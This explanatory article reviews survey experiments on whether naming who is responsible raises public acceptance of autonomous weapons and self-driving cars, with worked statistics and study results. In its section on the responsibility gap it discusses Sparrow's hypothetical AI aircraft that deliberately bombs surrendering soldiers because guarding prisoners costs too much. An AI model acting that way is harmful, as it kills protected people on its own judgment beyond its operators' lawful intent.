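# Survey experiments on whether assigning blame changes public acceptance of autonomous systems

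## The question and how experiments test it

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include weapons that pick their own targets, self-driving cars, and programs that turn down loan applications. When such a machine harms somebody, it can be hard to say who should be held responsible. People who write about the law and ethics of these machines often suspect that this is part of why the public resists them. If they are right, acceptance should rise when a named person or firm is held responsible.

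In a survey experiment on whether assigning blame changes acceptance, researchers show several hundred or several thousand people a short scenario about an autonomous system. A randomly chosen group also reads an accountability statement, a sentence that names the person or organisation that will answer for harm. The researchers then compare acceptance between the two groups. Acceptance can mean approving of a system, choosing it over an alternative, buying it or using it. It matters which of these a study measured, because someone may approve of driverless taxis for other people but never ride in one.

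*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested the hypothesis that public support for autonomous weapons increases when people learn that officers in the chain of command will be held responsible for unlawful deaths. Support did not increase in its June 2022 experiment on Americans.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives a philosophical argument for the idea that nobody is responsible for what a machine does. It starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. The principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how a device behaves, the operator accepts it on those terms, and responsibility passes to the operator along with control. Someone who burns down a house with a candle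 is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. Better programming would not help, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

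*Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the philosophical debate, describes a responsibility gap as a case where people have a strong sense that someone should bear a certain amount of responsibility, but no one does under the usual theories. A harm that is no one's fault is not enough to create a gap. If a storm flattens a house that everyone took reasonable care to protect, the owner may want someone to blame, but few people think anyone deserves it.

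The argument's most famous case comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and made clear that they want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

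Sparrow first considered the programmers. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns from its surroundings, the less they control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target, but Sparrow argued that this reasoning fails for a weapon that really selects its own targets, because its orders no longer determine what it does. Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concluded that sending such weapons to war is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

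Armies could declare the officer responsible, an option Sparrow considered and thought unjust. An accountability statement in a survey does the same thing, so it doesn't answer his objection. It doesn't show respondents that the officer controlled the weapon, and those who find it reassuring may simply be content that somebody will be punished.

Other scholars doubt that the gap exists. According to Rosendorf and colleagues, Marcus Schulzke argues that armies already spread responsibility up the chain of command, and that superiors can answer for harm a machine does to the extent that they failed to prevent it. The dispute rests partly on claims about ordinary people, such as Sparrow's remark that we typically "baulk" at calling a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023) therefore presented Sparrow's bombing case to Americans,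 Japanese and Germans in a questionnaire. It also considered the "retribution gap", the philosopher John Danaher's name for cases where people wish to punish but no one is a fair target.

### Blame, accountability and liability

Everyday speech runs these words together, and a survey question that does the same is hard to interpret. Blame is a respondent's judgement of how far someone or something is at fault for a harm. It is an opinion, and people can direct it at a machine. Accountability is an arrangement under which a particular person or organisation will have to answer for harm, for instance by explaining it or by facing dismissal or trial. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty, whether or not anybody thinks the liable party is at fault. (Philosophers cut things differently. In *Responsibility Gaps*, "accountability" belongs to those whom it is apt to blame,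 and "answerability" to those who owe an explanation.)

A carmaker under a no-fault rule may have to pay for a crash that nobody thinks it could have prevented. Victims can also have good reason to blame someone they cannot sue, and Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is largely about this problem. The report, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its example of civil liability is United States law, which makes the armed forces immune from lawsuits over wartime combat and gives similar protection to contractors who build weapons to the government's specifications. Victims could therefore be unable to sue either one.

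Human Rights Watch argues that criminal law does little better. Under command responsibility, military superiors answer for unlawful acts by their subordinates that they should have prevented. The principle presupposes that the subordinate committed a crime, and a robot cannot form the intention that a crime requires. Even without that obstacle, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew or should have known what the weapon was about to do. The commander must also have been able to stop it, which is doubtful if communications had failed or the weapon acted too fast. Human Rights Watch also considers a no-fault compensation fund for victims inadequate, because it would neither punish nor deter.

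Telling respondents that "the company will compensate anyone the machine injures" is quite different from telling them that "the commander will face trial," although both statements name someone responsible. If one statement raises acceptance and the other does not, the studies need not contradict each other.

### Why polls cannot settle the matter

Opinion polls seem to support the suspicion. Between November 2020 and January 2021, the polling company Ipsos asked 20,505 adults in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 61 per cent opposed their use in war and 21 per cent supported it. Among the opponents, 53 per cent said they were concerned that the weapons would be "unaccountable". Amnesty International reported almost the same share, 54 per cent,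 from a 2018 poll in 26 countries.

The figure is stable, but it does not show that accountability changes anyone's view. Opponents could give several reasons: 66 per cent also said that the weapons cross a moral line, 42 per cent worried about technical failures and 24 per cent thought them illegal. Someone who objects to any machine killing people can agree that the machines would be unaccountable too, and would still object if a general promised to answer for every death. The published reasons also come only from opponents. If half of the supporters share the worry about accountability, it does not distinguish them from opponents.

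In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf and colleagues compared people's beliefs about accountability with their preference between autonomous and remote-controlled drones. They found that 57 per cent thought it harder to establish legal accountability for civilian deaths when an autonomous drone caused them than when a remote-controlled one did, and 55 per cent said the same of moral responsibility. But people who held these beliefs were no less likely than others to prefer the autonomous drone.

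Asking respondents directly whether accountability would change their minds is not a reliable test. Such questions can yield inaccurate or untruthful answers, according to EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. People are not especially good at predicting their opinions under conditions they have not encountered. An experiment avoids this problem by presenting different conditions to different people and comparing their answers.

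### A vignette experiment, step by step

In a vignette experiment, respondents read randomly varied versions of a short scenario and then answer the same questions. Suppose a town council wants to run a driverless bus at night, and researchers want to know whether naming someone who will be held responsible for any injuries makes people more willing to accept it.

1. The researchers recruit 1,000 adults and ask about their age, politics and feelings about technology. They do this before the scenario, which therefore cannot colour the answers.
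2. A computer assigns each person at random to one of two groups of 500. On average the groups will then be alike in everything, including traits that nobody thought to measure.
3. Both groups read about the bus. Only the treatment group also reads the accountability statement: "If the bus injures anyone, the director of the bus company will answer for it in court." The other 500 people are the control group.
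4. Everyone answers the outcome question, which measures acceptance: "Should the council run this bus, yes or no?"
5. Everyone then reads that the bus has hit a cyclist and rates, from 1 to 7, how far the director, the council, the manufacturer and the bus itself are at fault. This measures blame.
6. A manipulation check comes last: "According to the text, who will answer if the bus injures someone?"

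The order matters because describing the crash with the cyclist before the outcome question might put people off the bus regardless of who was accountable. Placing the manipulation check before the outcome question would also draw more attention to the accountability statement than the scenario does.

The check helps researchers distinguish respondents who missed the statement from those who read it and did not care. Excluding everyone who answers it wrongly can bias the results. To pass, the treatment group has to remember a sentence and the control group has to notice that there was none, so different kinds of people fail in each group, and the respondents who remain may no longer be comparable.

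When the control text does not mention responsibility, many people will still assume that somebody at the bus company would be held responsible, so they learn nothing new from the treatment statement. EGAP describes the general problem. If people have met the information before the survey, even the control group has in effect received the treatment, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Researchers can add a third group, whose text makes clear that no one will be held responsible. That usually gives a larger contrast, but it also measures how much people dislike an explicit denial of responsibility.

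### A conjoint experiment, step by step

A vignette experiment of this kind varies one thing. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge or choose between options with several features that vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. EGAP gives the example of a study of Americans' views on immigration by Hainmueller and colleagues. Each respondent saw five pairs of invented immigrants who differed in up to nine respects, such as education, profession and country of origin. For each pair, respondents chose which immigrant should enter the country and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

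For the night bus, each respondent would see two services side by side. A computer would draw the features of each separately:

- who answers for injuries: no one named, the bus company, or the manufacturer;
- how often the bus crashes compared with buses that people drive: half as often, equally often, or twice as often;
- whether an attendant rides along;
- the fare.

Each respondent chooses between two services five times, with a new pair each time, so 1,000 respondents make 5,000 choices between 10,000 described services. Because the computer draws every feature independently, services where the company is named as responsible have, on average, the same crash rates, attendants and fares as services where no one is named. The researchers can therefore measure the effect of naming the company by comparing how often respondents choose each kind of service. If respondents chose 53 per cent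 of the services with the company named and 47 per cent of those with no one named, naming the company raises a service's chance of being chosen by 6 percentage points. The same data show the effect of halving the crash rate.

This comparison of weights is the design's main appeal. But researchers can't tell from a choice between two buses whether the respondent wants either of them. The layout also puts accountability in its own row, next to safety and price, so respondents may give it more attention than they would in a news report. And one person's five choices resemble one another, so a researcher who treats them as the choices of five people will overstate the precision of the result.

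### Differences, odds and the size of the sample

Write p₁ for the share of the treatment group that accepts the system, p₀ for the share of the control group, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of people in the two groups. The estimated effect of the accountability statement is the difference in proportions:

d = p₁ − p₀

Its standard error describes how far d would typically stray from the true effect through the luck of the draw:

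SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Suppose 250 of the 500 people who read the statement accept the night bus, as do 220 of the 500 who did not read it. Then d is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of d, so it runs from just below zero to about 12 points. The data are therefore consistent with the statement having no effect and with it raising acceptance by about 12 points.

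Many studies report an odds ratio instead, because logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no answers, produces one:

OR = ( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) / ( p₀/(1 − p₀) )

For the bus, the odds ratio is 1.27, where 1 means no effect. Other values are hard to interpret because the change in acceptance depends on its starting level. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, but only from 10 to about 14 per cent.

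The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of n people each it is roughly

MDE ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

The bus study's minimum detectable effect is nearly 9 points. If the statement raised acceptance by 6 points, the study would miss the effect about half the time. To detect a 3-point effect reliably, it would need about 4,300 people in each group. Many experiments on autonomous systems have a few hundred people per group, and when one finds "no significant effect", the first thing to work out is its minimum detectable effect.

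### From statement to blame, from blame to acceptance

The claim that naming someone as responsible raises acceptance assumes that the statement changes whom people blame, or how much, and that this change in blame alters what they will accept. Randomly assigning the statement gives an unbiased estimate of its effect on blame and of its overall effect on acceptance. It doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the effect of blame on acceptance, because blame itself isn't randomly assigned. People who distrust machines may both blame the bus company more and want the bus less, which would make blame and acceptance correlated even if neither influenced the other.

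The second link, from blame to acceptance, could be positive or negative. The theory being tested predicts that respondents who can blame the director will feel reassured. But a respondent who finds a lot to blame the director for may just as easily conclude that the company should not be running buses.

An accountability statement can also clearly change blame without detectably changing acceptance, because its effect on acceptance through blame is the product of two effects that may both be small. Suppose the statement raises blame on the director by half a point on the seven-point scale, and each extra point of blame raises acceptance by 4 percentage points. If these effects simply add up, the statement raises acceptance through blame by 0.5 × 4, or 2 percentage points, and a study would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

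### Information equivalence

A rise in acceptance would also be hard to interpret, because the statement may have changed more than one belief. If a company's director is ready to go to court, respondents may infer that its bus is safe. They may accept the bus for that reason and care very little about who is held responsible.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave the missing condition its name. Information equivalence holds when a statement changes only the belief it is meant to change. Let Z be 1 for people who read the accountability statement and 0 for people who do not, and let B stand for a respondent's background beliefs, for example about how well the company built its bus. Then for every respondent

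B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

If this fails, the difference in acceptance is still a true effect of the sentence. It need not be an effect of accountability.

The condition often fails. In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was building nuclear weapons, and varied whether the text called it a democracy. The label changed all ten background beliefs they checked. Respondents thought the democracy was richer, more Christian and more likely to be a US ally, as real democracies tend to be. Asking people to treat the case as abstract did not help. Specifying details such as trade and alliances reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but the other differences stayed large. Conjoint experiments rely on the same remedy, since they also specify some features and leave respondents to imagine the rest.

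A story in which something like chance decided the outcome worked best. An officer shot at the president, and either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the country remained a democracy. But leaving the outcome to chance does not always work. In another experiment, a lottery decided whether an employee got a free childcare place, and respondents still drew different conclusions about the employer depending on the result, possibly because a win suggested that there were plenty of places. Even when information equivalence fails, the result may still hold. Americans were less willing to attack the democracy in every version of the nuclear scenario.

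An effect sometimes disappears when an experiment controls what respondents infer from the scenario. Earlier research had found that people support military action more readily when drones carry it out, apparently because no soldiers are at risk. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that respondents were also inferring something about the conflict from the choice of weapon, since leaders may choose drones for the conflicts that are most dangerous for ground forces. When three experiments led respondents to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops depended on the weather, support for the two no longer differed.

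A vignette could also make accountability a matter of chance, as in the weather example. It might explain that the bus depot happens to stand just inside, or just outside, a county whose law makes company directors answer for injuries. The director has then not volunteered to be accountable, so the statement is no longer a sign of confidence in the bus. Respondents may still think that a director who risks a trial will take more care, but Dafoe and colleagues would not count that as a violation. They define background beliefs as beliefs about things that the factor under study does not affect, and accountability might really lead to extra care. A researcher who wants to know whether people value accountability for its own sake also has to hold the belief about care fixed, for instance by giving both groups the same crash rate. A researcher who wants to know whether an accountability law would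 make the bus more popular should leave that belief free to change.

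## Whom people blame when the scenario names no one

An accountability statement adds little if people already assume that the party it names will be held responsible, as many would assume about the company that runs the night bus. Researchers can find out what people assume by describing a harm without saying who is responsible, then asking who is to blame. Most researchers who have done this described car crashes.

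People do not always expect the party they blame to be held liable. A respondent may blame a carmaker entirely and still think its lawyers will help it avoid paying. That respondent would learn something new from a statement that the carmaker will have to pay, even though they already blame the carmaker.

### Five actors and three kinds of car

Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, asked 396 Australians about a car that hits a pedestrian at an intersection. Each person read one version. The car was an ordinary one, a semi-autonomous one that drives itself but may ask its driver to take over, or a fully autonomous one with no steering wheel or pedals. The pedestrian either walked away or died. Respondents then rated five actors from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot of blame), with these average results:

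| Actor | Ordinary car | Semi-autonomous car | Fully autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Pedestrian | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| The car itself | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Manufacturer | 1.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Government | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Respondents blamed the driver less only when the car had no steering wheel. They blamed the driver of a semi-autonomous car as much as the driver of an ordinary one, although the definition they read required the semi-autonomous car's driver to act only when the car prompted it, and the story included no such prompt. The pedestrian's death made little difference to how respondents assigned blame, except that they blamed the government somewhat more.

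Respondents' blame ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. The five averages sum to 14.6 for the ordinary car, 19.3 for the semi-autonomous car and 19.1 for the fully autonomous one, so people assigned more blame overall when a machine did the driving. This counts against the idea that ordinary people see nobody at fault in a machine's accident. It does not refute Matthias or Sparrow, because their responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, not who receives it.

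Telling people that the manufacturer of a fully autonomous car will be held responsible would add little, since they already rate its blame at 5.3 out of 7. Telling them that the passenger will be held responsible would surprise them more, but it would name someone they hardly blame. The passenger's rating is still above the minimum, which earlier research traced partly to a belief that occupants should have foreseen that the car might do harm, according to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026).

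The sample was not representative of Australia. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, email lists and a student pool, and 71 per cent were women. But the shift in blame from user to maker is large, and Li and colleagues, whose 2016 scenarios the Australian team adapted, also found it.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In five experiments on Americans, Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) studied cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made a mistake. The main driver could be a machine, similar to Tesla's Autopilot, or a human with a machine standing by, similar to Toyota's Guardian, which can override the person at the wheel.

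In one kind of crash only one of them errs: the main driver is keeping correctly to the lane when the second driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other kind both err, because the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the second driver does nothing. Respondents rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. In September 2017 the team put these cases to 786 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages:

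| Crash | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives correctly, machine swerves into a pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drives correctly, human swerves into a pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives at a pedestrian, machine does not step in | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives at a pedestrian, human does not step in | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver errs, people blame that driver, whether human or machine. When both err, people blame the machine less than the human, whichever role the machine has. A car with two machine drivers that made the same two mistakes scored 68 for blame, 11 to 15 points higher than a machine that shared the driving with a human.

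The gap between human and machine appeared in all five experiments, but its size varied widely. It was about 17 points in both 2017 experiments. In January 2019, when 375 Mechanical Turk workers read the story as a mock newspaper article, it was 11 points. Two months later the polling company YouGov showed the same kind of article to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.9. That difference is probably real but very small, and it would be nearly as accurate to say that Americans blame the two about equally. Since little except the respondents had changed, Mechanical Turk workers seem to lean towards the machine more than other Americans do.

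In the remaining experiment, from November 2016, the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The gap was 3.6 points, and the 2018 version of the paper, which still included respondents who had rated the car's programmer, reported no effect of driver type.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human operator closest to an accident takes the blame for a machine's failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Awad and Levine describe a case that seems to fit. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in May 2016 and killed its occupant, a rumour spread, for which nobody found evidence, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, and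 press attention turned to him.

The human drivers in these experiments had made a mistake, however, so blaming them was not obviously unfair. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to Elish's idea in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They started from the premise that people find it hard to take over at a moment's notice when automation fails. Participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

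### Why other experiments find more blame for the machine

Liu and Du (*Risk Analysis*, 2022) found what looks like the opposite. Their participants read about a semi-autonomous car that crashed because of either its automation or its human driver. According to a Society for Risk Analysis release, *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer for an automation-caused crash more than they blamed the driver for a driver-caused one. They also wanted more compensation for the victim of the automation-caused crash, and judged that crash more severe and less acceptable. These differences held whether the victim was injured or killed.

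Later work, such as *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024), presents the two findings as conflicting, but differences in study design explain most of the conflict. In the crash behind Awad and Levine's main finding, both the human and the machine made mistakes, and the researchers measured how respondents divided the blame between them. Liu and Du described two separate crashes, one caused by the machine and one by the driver, and compared how much each was blamed for its own crash. Human and machine shared control in both studies, so control does not explain the difference. The same person could think it worse for a machine to fail than for a person to fail, and also think that a person who was there to catch the machine's failure, and didn't, is more to blame than the machine.

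Some disagreement remains. The closest match to Liu and Du in the American data is the crash in which only the second driver errs, where the machine scored 84 and the human 87. In the May 2017 experiment, with 779 respondents, a fully autonomous car that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 76, and so did the driver of an ordinary car. Liu and Du would predict a higher score for the machine. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point to a difference in the texts. Liu and Du attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness", whereas Awad and Levine described the same movement of the car in both cases. A malfunction may affect every car of the same model, which is a reason to take it more seriously than one driver's lapse of attention.

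Wording cannot fully explain the results, because other researchers have found more blame for machines that drive alone. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared a human driver with an automated vehicle in situations ranging from easy to hard. People blamed both less in difficult situations, but they blamed the machine more than the human throughout. By contrast, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whichever party had violated a norm, whether human or machine. Their three studies, with 628 participants, examined people and machines acting independently of each other.

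The number of parties that a questionnaire lists may also matter. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) always asked about two parties, and it suggests that people would probably blame each one more if it were the only one listed. Unless the car had two human or two machine drivers, Awad and Levine's respondents rated a human and a machine together, which invites comparison.

Recent reviews do not find a general tendency to blame machines more. In a meta-analysis of 468 effect sizes, Zhou (2025) found that people attributed less responsibility to artificial agents than to humans. However, its studies compared people who dealt with an artificial agent with people who dealt with another person, whereas respondents in a crash experiment are onlookers. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and treated blame as one sign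 that people see a machine as a moral agent. Human-like behaviour and cultural context were among the factors that encouraged this view, which suggests that the starting level of blame varies across machines and countries.

### Judges deciding matched cases

Unlike blame in a questionnaire, a judge's view of fault decides who pays. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave short hypothetical cases to 967 judges at judicial conferences in the United States and Canada. In the first study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio read about a taxi that drove straight into a woman who was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. The taxi was either driven by a human or self-driving, and glare from a mirrored building had misled the driver or the sensors. The judges also read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

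Judges who read about a self-driving taxi assigned it 52 per cent of the fault on average, while those who read about a human driver assigned the driver 43 per cent. Both groups assigned the rest to the pedestrian. The difference matters under these states' rules, because a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. In the taxi group, 67 per cent of judges put at least half of the fault on the taxi, which would allow the pedestrian to recover some money, compared with 51 per cent who did so for the human driver.

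The result depends partly on which human the judges had in mind. In Minnesota and Texas, judges assigned 39 per cent of the fault to a driver named Brad, 43 per cent to one named DeShawn and 47 per cent to one named Bonnie. The self-driving taxi's share differed significantly from the two men's but not from Bonnie's. A researcher who had used only a woman's name might have concluded that judges treat machines and people alike.

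In the second study, 436 judges from Texas, Ohio, New York, the federal courts and Canada were asked to set damages for pain and suffering after the taxi company had accepted full liability. Nearly a quarter gave no figure. The others awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi had driven itself and $256,000 when a person had driven it. A few very large awards raised these averages, and the median was $100,000 in both groups. The clearest difference was in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 13 per cent for the human driver's accident and 6 per cent for the self-driving taxi's.

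These cases come close to testing a situation in which accountability is already settled. In both versions of the second study, the same company had accepted liability, but the judges still treated the self-driving taxi's accident as somewhat worse. Knowing who would pay evidently did not remove whatever they held against the taxi, although Rachlinski and Wistrich did not ask whether the judges would accept such taxis on the road.

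### Whether blame and acceptance move together

Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff measured blame and trust in the same people. In their first experiment, 206 people in the United Kingdom saw six traffic scenarios, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half read that an autonomous system with an impeccable safety record was driving, and half read that the driver was an experienced human with the same record. After each scenario, they rated on 11-point scales how much blame the human or system deserved and how much they trusted that driver to operate safely in future. Trust in future safety is closer to acceptance than blame is, but people can trust a car without wanting one.

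In five of the six scenarios, people blamed the autonomous system more than the human. The exception was a car that passes a stopped bus just as people step into the road in front of it. Participants blamed the human more in that case, perhaps because an attentive person expects passengers to cross after getting off. To test this explanation, the team gave another 200 people in the United Kingdom pairs of scenarios with strong or weak warning signs. In one pair, two pedestrians on the kerb were either quarrelling fiercely or chatting pleasantly before one of them stepped out. Participants blamed the human more when the warning was strong and the machine more when it was weak. The effect was small, at about 2 per cent of the variance, but in the direction the researchers had predicted.

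In the bus scenario, people blamed the human more than the machine but still trusted him more, though the gap in trust narrowed. Across the first experiment, participants who blamed the autonomous system more trusted it less, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.49 depending on how the scenario ended. Blame therefore accounts for about a tenth to a quarter of the variation in trust. Participants' prior opinions of autonomous cars were a better predictor, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.62.

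These patterns do not show that blame makes people reject a machine, because the researchers randomised who was driving, not how much people blamed the driver. In the Cardiff data, attitudes before the experiment hardly correlated with blame (between −0.05 and 0.13), which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation that general distrust of machines both raises blame and lowers trust.

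The crash itself is a more likely common cause of blame and low acceptance. When a car swerves into a parked vehicle, people have reason both to blame it and to expect more accidents, and a promise that the manufacturer will pay removes at most the reason for blame. Liu and his colleagues suggest another common cause, which is that crashes due to automation provoke stronger negative feelings. Those feelings could make people both blame the machine more and find the crash less acceptable.

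Responsibility and trust can rise together. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI system played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew from small to large, the average responsibility people gave it rose from 2.0 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, and their trust in it rose from 3.2 to 3.7. This does not contradict the Cardiff result, because the study measured responsibility for a decision rather than blame for a harm, but it shows that people do not automatically distrust whatever they hold responsible.

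One expert interviewed for *'That's just weird'* (2025) thought that a victim's family might come to terms with a machine's fatal error more easily than with a person's, because there is no "face to blame".

The clearest case of people giving more support to a system they blame more involves weapons. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed military personnel of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and, separately, a group of civilians. Respondents read about an attack on an approaching vehicle by a drone that was either human-operated or autonomous. The civilians blamed the autonomous drone more and supported it less, as one would expect if blame drove rejection. The military personnel also supported the autonomous drone less, but they blamed the human-operated one more. Both samples were small, and Verdiesen and colleagues warn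 against comparing them directly, but the military result does not depend on that comparison.

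## Telling people that a commander will answer for an autonomous weapon

Verdiesen and colleagues studied whom Dutch soldiers and civilians blame for a drone attack. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether establishing in advance who is to blame makes people more willing to accept the weapon. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, they told some Americans that military officers would have to answer for unlawful deaths. All participants then chose between a drone controlled by a pilot and one that picks its own targets.

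### Command responsibility

*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) explains that command responsibility applies only if commanders themselves failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent their subordinates' war crimes. The article argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility by dividing up the decision-making. Human Rights Watch also objects that a robot cannot commit the underlying crime.

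Rosendorf and colleagues answer such doubts by citing Michael Schmitt and Schulzke, who argues that responsibility can extend up the chain of command. Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argues that people remain responsible even though nobody controls which targets the weapon picks after launch. Programmers decided how to program it and commanders decided when to use it, so they can be held responsible for atrocities if they acted with disregard for the law.

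An accountability statement in a survey doesn't address this dispute. It presents as a fact of the scenario that officers will answer for unlawful deaths. Respondents who share Human Rights Watch's doubts may not believe it.

### Five versions of a drone strike

The researchers recruited 999 American adults through the online platform Prolific between 7 and 9 June 2022. They set quotas for gender and party, but the sample was better educated than the country, with 63 per cent holding a degree compared with 48 per cent in census figures.

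Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander had to decide which drone to send. A human pilot would choose the remote-controlled drone's targets, while a computer program would choose the autonomous drone's targets with no human input after activation. Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger but might kill civilians by mistaking them for insurgents.

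The text then differed between five groups. The control group read nothing more. A second group read that the two drones had been equally likely to misidentify civilians in previous operations. A third group read the same thing plus the accountability statement, which said that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising such risks and would have to answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. The last two groups read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier, by a modest margin for one group and a large margin for the other.

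The experiment counted respondents as accepting the autonomous drone if they said the commander should use it instead of the remote-controlled one. Respondents could first answer "neither", but then had to pick one. Choosing the remote-controlled drone therefore doesn't necessarily mean opposing autonomous weapons. In the control group, 93 per cent preferred the remote-controlled drone, whereas about 55 per cent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons in a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter.

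Rosendorf and colleagues give the size of each comparison, its odds ratio and its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the true effect were zero). Only one set of head counts fits all of these figures:

| Version of the scenario | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information about risk (control group) | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal risk | 202 | 28 (14%) |
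| Equal risk and the accountability statement | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Remote-controlled drone modestly riskier | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 204 | 137 (67%) |

The test of the accountability statement compares the second and third groups, 391 people in all. Of those who read the statement, 31 chose the autonomous drone and 158 did not; of those who did not read it, 28 chose it and 174 did not. The odds ratio is

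OR = (31/158) / (28/174) = 1.22

with a p-value of 0.48. The result stayed null when the researchers added control variables, weighted the sample to resemble the population, or dropped people who failed the manipulation check.

By contrast, when respondents read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the share choosing the autonomous drone rose from 14 to 62 per cent, an odds ratio of 10.24. A larger difference in risk raised the share only slightly further, and about a third of respondents still chose the remote-controlled drone. Michael Horowitz had earlier found that opposition to autonomous weapons also weakened when they were more useful militarily.

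The second and third groups read the same risk figures, so the statement was less likely to change acceptance by making the weapon seem safer. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about whether a real accountability rule would win support by making officers more careful.

### What the null result can rule out

The statement raised the share choosing the autonomous drone by 2.5 percentage points, from 13.9 to 16.4 per cent. The standard error of that difference is

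SE = √( 0.164 × 0.836/189 + 0.139 × 0.861/202 ) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 10. The minimum detectable effect, with about 195 people per group, is

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √( 2 × 0.139 × 0.861/195 ) ≈ 0.098

or nearly 10 points. (The formula is slightly generous, because answers vary more as the share rises from 14 per cent towards 25. Allowing for that gives about 11 points.)

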